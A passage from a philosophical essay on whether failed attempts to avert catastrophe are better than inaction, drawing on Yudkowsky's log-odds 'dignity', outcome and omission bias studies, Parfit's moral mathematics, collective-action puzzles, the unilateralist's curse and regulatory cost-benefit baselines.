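By this standard, trying and failing can be better than doing nothing. An attempt earns dignity if it improves the odds, even if humanity then dies out, while Idle earns none. Yudkowsky applied the idea to his own institute, which by his account had failed to work out how to make AI safe. He did not regret that it had tried, because he thought it would have been much sadder to face the end wondering whether one serious effort would have been enough. But on his view, an attempt that doesn't change the odds earns nothing, and one that is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to avert one loses dignity, however heroic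 it looks.

Log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so the action that is best for one is also best for the other. But the credit an action gets can differ greatly between the two measures. Suppose Try adds one in a million to humanity's chance of survival. If that chance was already 90%, Try adds about 0.000016 bits. If it was one in a million, Try doubles it and adds a full bit, which is over 60,000 times as much. Either way, Try saves 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people alive now. Bits of dignity may help people keep working when the situation looks hopeless, but it would be strange to praise one donor 60,000 times as much as another for the same expected good.

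Most of the objections were to the attitude rather than the reasoning about odds. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, grants for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and should maximise its log odds of survival. But he finds the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing and says it would make him less likely to improve those odds. The "outs" in his title are the cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one, and a player who can win only if the next card is a queen should play as if it will be.

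Assuming whatever would have to be true for a plan to work is a good strategy in card games, but Yudkowsky warned against doing it in a catastrophe. People who do this rarely stop at one assumption. If they make three, each with an independent one in ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a one in a thousand chance of being real. They may also waste money that a more realistic project could have used, or do something harmful because they think everyone is doomed anyway.

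Another critic said that the outcome matters, not how hard we try, and that dignity won't matter if nobody is left. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a noble failure makes extinction less bad. The word "dignity" makes it easy to confuse that view with Yudkowsky's, but the reply has less force against his measure, which is based on improving the odds rather than on effort.

Others who work on AI risk are less gloomy. They think luck could be enough for humanity to survive, even if AI safety work has no great successes and the field hardly grows. Many human achievements look messy up close, and a bed net with holes can still prevent malaria. If this is right, a modest and imperfect attempt may be well worth making, and hopelessness is a poor excuse for doing nothing. But it also means humanity could survive mostly through luck, in which case a great many people would be in Oscar's position.

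### Sincere but careless

Good intentions aren't enough to improve the odds. Suppose Petra sincerely wants to prevent a pandemic and pays for research on dangerous viruses, but doesn't ask about the laboratory's safety record. The research has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe. But the laboratory is badly run, as she could have learned from a few phone calls, so the research also has a two-in-a-million chance of causing one. On balance, her gift adds 8,000 expected deaths. She has made a worse choice than Oscar, who did nothing, and it is her own fault that she doesn't know it.

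Nagel discusses a driver who hasn't had his brakes checked. If no child runs into the road, he will blame himself only slightly, but if his brakes fail and he kills one, he will blame himself for the death. He is equally negligent in both cases. By the same reasoning, Petra deserves as much blame if no virus escapes as if one does, and in nearly every possible future none will. So careless people who try can escape blame through luck, just as people who do nothing can.

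Kant's idea of a good will fits Leila better than Petra. Nagel quotes Kant's claim that a good will would "sparkle like a jewel" even if it achieved nothing, and someone might defend Petra on that basis. But for Kant, a person with a good will does more than wish for a good result. They use every means in their power, and Petra could easily have phoned the laboratory.

Carelessness is easier to forgive if it only makes the attempt less effective. If Petra had chosen a safe project with a tenth of Try's chance of success, she would have saved 800 lives in expectation. That is fewer than the 2,000 she could have saved with malaria nets, but much better than nothing. She would deserve some credit for caring and for doing some good, and some criticism for not spending an afternoon comparing projects.

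### Blame for getting involved

The blame people receive may have little to do with what they deserve. In *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015), the blogger Jai Dhyani argues that many people hold you responsible for a problem once you notice it or get involved at all, even if you make it slightly better. The name comes from an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which observing a particle changes it.

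One of Jai's examples is Homebase, a programme for homeless people in New York. In 2010 the city chose applicants at random and tracked those it turned away as a control group. By his account, the programme was already helping as many people as it could, so the study left nobody worse off. But the Manhattan borough president demanded that the city stop the study immediately and accused it of making guinea pigs of its most vulnerable people.

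In 2012, BBH Labs gave wifi equipment to 13 homeless volunteers in Austin, Texas, so they could offer internet access to festivalgoers. The volunteers received $20 a day plus donations. Critics compared the scheme to a science-fiction dystopia. Almost everyone else had done nothing for homeless people in Austin that day, and no articles criticized them for it.

One reader replied that people condemn such schemes because the schemes seem to damage something valuable, not because they help too little. Paying people for their blood, for example, may turn an act of generosity into a sale. Another reader worried that companies that profit from a problem will want it to continue. Jai answered that doctors also profit from illness, but he accepted that private prisons might have an incentive to do harm.

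The wifi case partly supports the first reader. The critics may well have disliked the idea of people serving as equipment, and higher pay might not have helped. The New York case fits Jai's argument better, if his description is accurate, since the rejected applicants would have gone without a place anyway.

A fund that works on catastrophic risks could easily get the same reaction. If it runs a pandemic programme and a pandemic comes, journalists will ask why the programme didn't prevent it. They are unlikely to question the thousands of foundations that never had such a programme. Nadia will probably never have to explain herself either, because she is one of millions of people who did nothing, whereas Leila's name is on a failed project. This gives trustees who worry about their reputation a reason to do nothing. It doesn't show that they would deserve less blame for doing nothing, and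 if it discourages useful attempts, we have a reason to be more careful about whom we criticise.

### Judging by results

Experiments confirm that people often judge a decision by how it turned out. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a surgeon's decision to perform a risky operation with a known chance of success. People who read that the patient had died rated the decision worse than people who read that the patient had lived, although the surgeon had known the same things in both versions. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and it also occurs outside the laboratory. Coaches and journalists rate a footballer's whole match more highly if his shot goes in off the post than if it hits the post and stays out.

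The bias may depend on whether people compare the cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports studies by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which participants who compared two people whose conduct differed only in its result tended to blame both equally. When each participant read about only one person, those who read about the worse result assigned more blame. Nearly all of this difference arose because they also thought that person had been more negligent. They seem to have inferred from the harm that the person must have been at fault.

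This could affect both Nadia and Leila. Survivors who know only that Nadia did nothing may assume she ignored obvious warnings, and those who know only that Leila's project failed may assume it was badly run. If they could see all four donors together, they would be more likely to notice that Oscar did exactly what Nadia did. Real survivors will never see this comparison, but trustees could make it easier for them to judge by writing down, before acting, what they know and the reasons for their choice.

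### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

Other experiments test omission bias, the tendency to judge harm through inaction less severely than equal harm through action. In a 1991 study, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron told people about John, a tennis player about to face a much stronger opponent, Ivan. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains some. In one version, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. Ivan gets a stomach ache in both versions.

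Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated this with 313 Americans. It is the only replication listed on the page for *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* in FORRT's online record of repeated studies. Each person in the original had judged several versions, which invites comparison, whereas each person in the replication read only one version of each story. They still thought John more immoral when he recommended the dressing, by a little under half a standard deviation. The result was almost the same for a story about a witness to a car accident who either lies to the police or stays silent, so that the wrong driver may have to pay a fine.

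Participants also thought that people who acted had intended the harm more and had better understood what their behaviour would lead to. This may explain part of the effect, because if we are less sure that silent John meant Ivan to fall ill, we have a reason to blame him less. But participants expected people to regret harmful omissions slightly more than harmful actions, the reverse of what most people said about the two investors, Paul and George. Jamison and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the wrongdoers would be sorry they hadn't done more to get their way.

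The results on outcome bias were mixed. Participants judged the witness more harshly when the innocent driver was fined than when he wasn't, but they judged John about equally immoral whether or not he went on to win the match. In the original study, only 8 of 57 people rated John as more immoral when his plan worked, and only 6 rated the witness that way. Those people could see the versions together, so the low numbers fit Kneer and Machery's finding that direct comparison makes people less likely to judge by results.

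A later meta-analysis combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The bias was stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in people's own decisions. The meta-analysis also found some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. So the bias is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

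People also show it when their own money is at stake. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) ran games with 580 people in total. In one version, a player could press a red button that gave them 40 units of money and made a victim lose 120. Two other players could each press a green button to restore the victim's money, at a cost of 40, or 20 each if both pressed. If neither pressed green, a bystander could propose fines for the player who had pressed red and for the two who hadn't pressed green. The victim could accept or reject the proposal, and the victim and bystander shared the cost of punishing.

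People do not always excuse inaction. Players preferred to punish the person who had done the harm, but they also punished many of those who had failed to repair it. A substantial proportion of players thought it equally fair to punish both.

Handfield and colleagues suspected that people focus on punishing harmful acts because it is more efficient than punishing omissions. Only one person drops a piece of litter on a beach, but everyone nearby could have picked it up, so a rule against littering is easier to enforce than a duty to clean up. To test this, they also ran a version in which the harm required two people to press red but only one to refuse to press green, which made punishing omissions more efficient. Players shifted slightly towards punishing omissions, but on average they still preferred to punish the people who had acted.

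The same concern for efficiency could help explain why people rarely blame anyone for ignoring a catastrophic risk. Almost everyone ignores it, and nobody can punish that many people. But a foundation with $10 million and a good proposal to consider is much easier to single out.

None of these experiments directly tests whether people blame someone more for doing nothing than for trying and failing. John wants Ivan to fall ill, the witness wants to protect a guilty neighbour, and the players who press red do so for money. All of them resemble a fund that causes a catastrophe on purpose much more than one that tries to prevent a catastrophe and fails. When only one player in the button game could press red, a single green press was enough to save the victim's money, so nobody could try to help and fail. Omission bias gives some reason to expect that people would blame a fund more for an attempt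 that backfires than for doing nothing, but it doesn't predict how they would judge a harmless failure.

A direct test would describe Leila to one group and Nadia to another, with the same catastrophe and the same evidence beforehand, and ask how much blame each deserves. It would also need a third donor who bought malaria nets, to find out whether people object to doing nothing about the risk or only to leaving the money in the bank. Zeelenberg's experiment comes closer to this comparison, since one football coach made changes after a defeat and the other didn't. But the students judged which coach would feel more regret, and a coach can regret a decision that nobody would blame him for.

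## Many agents: shared inaction and shared attempts

Leila, Marcus, Nadia and Oscar could each afford a whole attempt, but most people can pay for only a small part of one. Suppose the $10 million for Try has to come from 100,000 people giving $100 each, and the programme can't start with less. One extra gift changes nothing if the appeal is going to raise more than it needs or fall well short. Each person can therefore say there is no point in giving, and if they all reason like this, the programme never starts.

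Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, finds the same puzzle in voting, the meat trade and climate change. Millions of people contribute to climate change by driving and flying, but it will surely be just as bad if one of them skips a trip.

### Parfit's moral mathematics

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described five mistakes that people make about such cases. One is to credit everyone with an equal share of what the group achieves. In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will lift them out. Four people are ready to do it. You could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. The four would save the miners without you, so if you joined them you would save no one extra and the ten would die. Counting equal shares would still favor joining, because your share of the hundred lives would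 be twenty.

Now suppose only three people are there and they need you as the fourth. Your share is just 25 lives, but you should join even if you could save fifty people elsewhere, because all hundred miners will die without you. In both cases, your choice should depend on how many more people live if you go. A donor to a programme that already has all the money it can use is like a fifth person on the platform.

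Another mistake is to ignore tiny chances. Parfit cites an estimate that one vote in a large, closely divided state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were about 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was about twice what the average American would gain from that candidate's victory. Parfit also imagines nuclear engineers who ignore one-in-a-million chances of disaster. If every component in every reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any day, one will happen fairly soon.

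People also go wrong by ignoring effects that are very small, or too small to notice. Suppose a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, desperately thirsty. A thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will share it equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, and once he has had a little water he can't feel the difference. But if everyone keeps their pint for this reason, the men stay thirsty.

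The remaining mistake is to consider only the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, both act wrongly even though neither makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit's explanation was that they kill him together. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he withdrew this explanation and argued that people never need to appeal to what they do together, and that each should choose the act with the best expected result, given what the others are likely to do.

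### Thresholds and buffers

For this to work, a small contribution must have some chance of making a large difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, shows how it might, using a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. The butcher doesn't notice each sale, but he orders another crate for every 25 chickens he sells. A shopper has no idea how many other people will buy a chicken that day. There is a one in 25 chance that the day's total, including hers, is an exact multiple of 25. In that case, he would have ordered one crate fewer if she had stayed away. The expected effect of her purchase is therefore

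1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

If exactly 25 people buy chickens, any of them, not just the 25th, could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people do, none of them could have prevented an order, not even the 50th, because the butcher would still have sold 66 and ordered two crates. The size of the crate doesn't change a shopper's expected effect, because with crates of 100, the chance of making a difference is a quarter as large and the effect is four times as large.

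The same reasoning seems to justify the $100 gift. If the gift has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding whether Try goes ahead, it saves 0.08 lives in expectation, compared with 0.02 if the donor buys malaria nets, which is the same four-to-one advantage the fund had.

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often know too much for this calculation to apply. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next. The customer who made the 18,001st purchase would therefore cause 5,000 more shirts to be printed. To cause one extra shirt on average, a customer would need about a one in 5,000 chance of making that purchase. But sales have never come near 18,000, so the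 real chance is almost zero. The unsold shirts act as a buffer between customers and production. Budolfson thinks similar buffers exist in the meat trade, where unsold meat can become dog food, and in electricity supply.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move the thresholds without removing them. A rancher may keep the same number of cattle this year whatever happens to the price, but lower profits will leave less money for cattle next year, and somebody may switch to raising sheep. A purchase also doesn't need an expected effect of a whole chicken to be wrong. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough. But Hedden concedes that no argument can settle the matter without evidence. The more someone knows about where the thresholds are and what other people will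 do, the more likely she is to find that her own act has almost no expected effect.

This reply works well for most charities. Richard's shirts fall apart within a month, so he can't save extras for later, whereas a charity can spend this year's surplus next year. The reply works less well for an appeal that has to reach $10 million by Friday. If the donor knows that the total will almost certainly be between $4 million and $6 million, she should spend her money on malaria nets instead.

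### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks some contributions are worth making even though they have no chance of making a difference, or too small a chance to matter. On her view, an act can help to bring about a result without the result depending on it. According to Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Nefsky sets two conditions for an act to help. The act must be able to be part of what causes the result, and it must still be possible that the result won't happen, at least partly because too few people acted this way.

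A parking meter example shows why the second condition is needed. A driver sees that somebody has paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, but she adds more money anyway. A police officer sees a time after six on the meter and doesn't give her a ticket. Her money is part of the reason she doesn't get one, but it didn't help, because she wouldn't have gotten a ticket for lack of payment anyway. Contributing a pint of water for the wounded men is different, as long as too few people might contribute.

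Kagan denies that there are cases in which no single contribution makes a difference. If no extra drop ever changed how a man felt, he would feel just as thirsty after a full pint as before the first drop, which is plainly false. So at least one drop must make a difference he can feel, and any given pint has a chance of supplying it. Hedden finds flaws in the existing attempts to prove this, but agrees that a series of equally good steps can't lead from a worse outcome to a better one.

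Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that being part of a group that does good is not enough of a reason to contribute. Imagine two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and a third has a quarter. The two bills buy three bars with or without the quarter. The third person can join in by adding the quarter, but has hardly any reason to, because it won't feed anybody. Wanting to express solidarity doesn't give people a reason to contribute their water either, because they could hold up a banner instead.

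Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account gives strange results. Suppose, instead of thousands of other people with water, there is one machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding your pint seems pointless, although the men may still go thirsty for lack of water. Nefsky could answer that a machine doesn't act, so nobody's failure to act would cause the men's thirst. But imagine 9,999 machines that may each release a pint, where everybody else on Earth will die unless enough machines release theirs. It is hard to believe that you have a reason to add your water if the others are people but none if they are machines.

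Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) argue in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* that the strength of a person's reason to contribute to a collective effort should be proportional to the expected benefits of the contribution. They point out that people have to choose between collective efforts as well as decide whether to join one. Without proportionality, it would be hard to explain why someone should spend an evening helping to organise a union instead of arguing with hostile strangers on social media.

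This seems right, and it limits how far Nefsky's account can support Try. A donor who learns that her $100 would help to prevent a catastrophe still has to compare it with $100 for malaria nets, which would also help someone. If the strength of her reason to give depends on expected benefits, she again has to multiply lives by probabilities.

Nefsky's account may explain more about what people owe over time. She thinks the duty to contribute is imperfect, meaning that people must contribute often enough, but not on every occasion. One drive on a sunny Sunday needn't be wrong, even though someone who never cuts back fails in a duty. Likewise, nobody would have to answer every appeal about pandemics, but a person who could easily help and ignored them all for forty years could not excuse each refusal by saying that one gift changes nothing.

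### When a group could have acted

Sometimes a disaster happens because nobody acted, although several people together could have prevented it. In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held imagined seven strangers in a subway car. One pulls another to the floor and strangles him while the other five, who together could have restrained the attacker, sit and watch. Held argued that even an unorganised collection of people can be responsible for failing to act when any reasonable person would see what to do. She also described bystanders who can't agree on how to rescue a man from a collapsed building. They may be responsible for failing to organise themselves to choose a method, even if they may not be responsible for failing to use the right one.

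Stephanie Collins's *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013) assigns duties to individuals, which avoids the objection that it is odd to say a carload of strangers has duties when it can't decide anything. Each person should take steps towards forming a group that can act. On the subway, this might mean standing up and shouting for help. A passenger who does so and gets no response has done her part, while those who stay silent haven't, although the victim dies either way. In this case a failed attempt is better than doing nothing, at least as far as blame is concerned.

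The equivalent for a catastrophic risk is harder to identify. Everyone on the subway can see the attack and knows that somebody has to stop it, whereas reasonable people disagree about which catastrophes are likely and what would prevent them. So it is more plausible to blame people for not setting up institutions that could decide what to do than for not backing a particular programme. Even then, one citizen's call for such an institution is much easier to miss than a shout in a subway car.

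Large funders have less excuse, since they are few and can talk to each other. Suppose two funds with $10 million each could jointly pay for a $20 million programme that has a three-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe. Half the money would achieve nothing. Each fund could instead save 2,000 people with malaria nets. The table shows the expected total number of lives they save.

| | Fund B joins the programme | Fund B buys nets |
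|---|---|---|
| Fund A joins the programme | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Fund A buys nets | 2,000 | 4,000 |

If both buy nets, neither could have done better by changing only its own choice. Parfit held in 1988 that each has then done the right thing, given what the other did, but that the two together have acted wrongly. He adds that only individuals can deserve blame, so if each is blameless, nobody is to blame.

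That would be too easy an excuse if neither fund had called the other. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit held that someone who chose the best act available to them may still have failed to do what they ought to do. They should have asked whether they belonged to a group that could do better, and persuaded it to act if they could. These two funds would have no trouble agreeing, unlike Rio and Renzo, who could talk and still both play safe. Even without a call, Fund A should join if it thinks there is more than a one in 12 chance that Fund B will.

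In this example, each fund has less reason to act if the other is likely to do nothing. When one rescuer is enough, though, each person has more reason to act if the others are likely to do nothing. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *More Drowning Children* (2025), imagines a caterer at a convention of 1,000 sociopaths who have all said they wouldn't save a drowning child. When a child falls into the lake, the caterer has to jump in, just as if nobody else were there. The others deserve blame because they could have saved the child too, but that doesn't reduce the caterer's obligation.

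Alexander doesn't think this duty is unlimited. In another of his cases, a river carries a drowning child past your house every hour. You save one a day and offer to pay 80% of the cost of a lifeguard, but your neighbour, who lives out of earshot, refuses to pay the other 20% and calls you a monster for not saving more. Alexander thinks you are obviously the better person, although the neighbour has never ignored a child drowning nearby.

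Alexander suggests asking what people would agree to before they knew whether they would be rich or poor, rescuer or victim. They would probably all agree to pay a modest amount into a common pot and, in an emergency, to leave the rescue to whoever was nearest. Since hardly anyone actually pays into the pot, he concludes that you should still save a child drowning nearby, but that giving your share when others don't is virtuous rather than obligatory.

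That may be fair to a householder who lives beside a river full of drowning children. It is less convincing for an idle fund, whose money is meant only for doing good. Work on catastrophic risk is also what a common pot would be for, because no one is "nearest" to a pandemic that hasn't started.

### A hundred long shots

A group can also make a sensible effort in which nearly everybody fails. Suppose 100 independent projects each have a 2% chance of success, and one success is enough to avert a catastrophe. The chance that all of them fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%, so

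P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

On average, two projects succeed and 98 fail. Nobody could have known in advance which projects to leave out, so a project's failure doesn't show that the money spent on it was wasted.

Even a successful project will often have made no difference. There is a 27% chance that exactly one project succeeds, in which case the catastrophe would have happened without it. There is a 60% chance that two or more succeed. Any one of them could then have been absent and the others would still have averted the catastrophe, as with the fifth person on Parfit's platform. Beforehand, each project has only about a 0.27% chance of deciding the outcome. At some point, the money for another project is therefore better spent on something else.

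Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended this way of spending money in his essay *Hits-based Giving* (2016). Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest, and he thought philanthropists could work the same way. He was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefits were large enough. His examples of past hits included the research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries, and the development of the contraceptive pill.

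The 87% figure depends heavily on the projects being independent. They might all rely on a single theory that has an even chance of being true, with each project having a 4% chance of success if the theory is true and no chance if it is false. Each still has a 2% chance overall, and the average number of successes is still two, but the chance of at least one success falls to 49%. If the theory has only a one in ten chance of being true, and each project then succeeds 20% of the time, the figure falls to 10%. If all 100 succeed or fail together, it is 2%. It may therefore be worth replacing some projects with slightly less promising ones that rely on different ideas.

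The result also depends on each project having a 2% chance. A hundred independent projects with Try's one-in-a-million chance would have only a one in 10,000 chance of producing a success. Reaching 87% would take about two million of them and cost about $20 trillion. A foundation that backs 2% projects will also find out after a few hundred grants whether any of them ever succeed. One that backs one-in-a-million projects never will, so it can hide bad judgement indefinitely by saying that most of its grants are supposed to fail.

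### When one mistaken agent is enough

Having many independent agents is an advantage when one success can save everybody, but a danger when one mistake can harm everybody. Ten laboratories might each be able to publish a discovery that would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication is a good idea, then

P(at least one publishes) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

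This is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even when all ten laboratories want the best for the world and are right 90% of the time. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

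Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They describe several ways to do this:

- **Talking it over.** The agents can share their evidence and reasons before anybody acts, although this may not be possible if the information is itself dangerous.
- **Correcting for the curse.** An agent can reason that her decision matters only if everybody else has decided against acting, and that this would be a sign that she is too optimistic. Bidders at an auction should be cautious for a similar reason, because the winner is often the one who has most overestimated the prize.
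- **Deferring to the group.** An agent can go along with a vote or a regulator, even if she still thinks the group is wrong.

If publication needs the votes of six of the ten laboratories, the chance that they wrongly publish falls from 65% to about one in 7,000. Giving every laboratory a veto would reduce that chance further, but it would also make useful discoveries easier to block. If the discovery is useful, and each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and his colleagues accept that a single agent who can spoil a good project is as worrying as one who can launch a bad one.

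They also discuss the objection that the world might be worse off if everybody had followed their advice in the past, because much of what people now see as progress came from dissidents who ignored the majority. They reply that the curse could still be real, because societies have often put too much pressure on people to conform, and a tendency to act alone may have partly made up for this. That reply is reasonable, but it means an agent has to know whether her own field is too timid or too bold before she can tell how far to defer.

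The 65% figure also assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same report, they will all publish or all hold back, and the chance is only 10%. A vote would not help then, because if the report is wrong, they will all make the same mistake.

The curse is a reason for restraint only when an attempt might backfire. If nine other foundations have read the proposal for Try and turned it down, the fund should take that as evidence that *q* is higher than it believes if they thought the proposal dangerous, but not if they only fund schools. When the worst possible outcome is wasted money, a foundation that backs an unpopular idea isn't endangering anyone, and its attempt may be one of the hundred long shots.

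### How public bodies count "no action"

Governments can require people to contribute and can stop a single laboratory from acting alone, so it matters a lot how officials treat the option of doing nothing. In the United States, Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of a new regulation. Agencies compare the regulation with a baseline, their best estimate of how the world would look without it. In principle, the baseline should include any catastrophe that might happen if the agency does nothing.

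In practice, analysts can easily leave the catastrophe out of the baseline. Imagine a rule that would cost $1 billion a year and lower the annual chance of a $10 trillion pandemic from 2% to 1.9%. The expected benefit is $10 billion a year, so the rule is well worth it. But if the analysts assume that the coming years will be like most past ones, their baseline contains no pandemic, so they calculate a benefit of zero and doing nothing appears to save $1 billion a year.

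*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) found no public regulatory assessment that tried to value preventing pandemics, bioterrorism or disasters from AI. Some of the climate models behind the government's estimate of the cost of carbon left out extreme warming, and the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Shulman and Thornley's calculation shows that agencies can apply ordinary cost-benefit methods to such risks, but they have to choose to do so.

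Phillips-Robins argues that officials who say they can't give a probability for something so uncertain still have to choose a policy, even if it is "do nothing", and that every choice is an implicit bet. A person who says that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but takes the subway to work, evidently thinks the chance is very small. This is a good reason not to treat inaction as neutral, but it doesn't show that officials have a precise probability in mind. If an agency rejects the $1 billion rule because of its cost, that suggests only that it thinks the rule would lower the annual chance of a pandemic by less than one in 10,000.

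Phillips-Robins also rejects the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. If clinical trials suggest that a new heart drug is safe and will save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that they missed a serious long-term problem affecting millions of people, the rule would make the regulator reject the drug. Yet even if the problem killed 2 million people, the expected number of deaths would be 20. The rule is no help with pandemics, because no policy can rule out the worst case. Phillips-Robins would have agencies start with cost-benefit analysis. When the result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, they would also have to explain in words why the policy makes sense. Agencies would also have to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field, which would make it harder for them to do nothing without giving a reason.

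Some laws require officials to consider the harm inaction might do. Since 2023, American agencies preparing an environmental impact statement have had to analyse any environmental damage that would result from not going ahead with a project.

Better analysis may not change much if officials and politicians have their own reasons to do nothing. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that a dollar spent on disaster preparation prevents about $15 of later damage, yet they found that American voters reward presidents for spending on relief but not on preparation. Phillips-Robins adds that a leader who spends money now to prevent a disaster in fifty years will get no thanks, and so is tempted to leave the problem to a successor.

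Regulators who approve new products have a further reason to delay. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, journalists can name the victims and Congress can ask who signed the approval. More people may die if it approves a good drug two years late, but their families will usually blame the disease. In 1974 the FDA's head, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he couldn't find a single congressional committee investigation into a failure to approve a new drug, whereas hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

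Some of this caution is reasonable, since a regulator who approves a harmful drug helps expose people to it, and a later approval can draw on more evidence. But an official who expects blame only for approvals will wait longer than patients would want. This can change when the people harmed by the delay know who they are. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures. People who will need a vaccine against a virus that hasn't yet appeared can't organise a protest like that.
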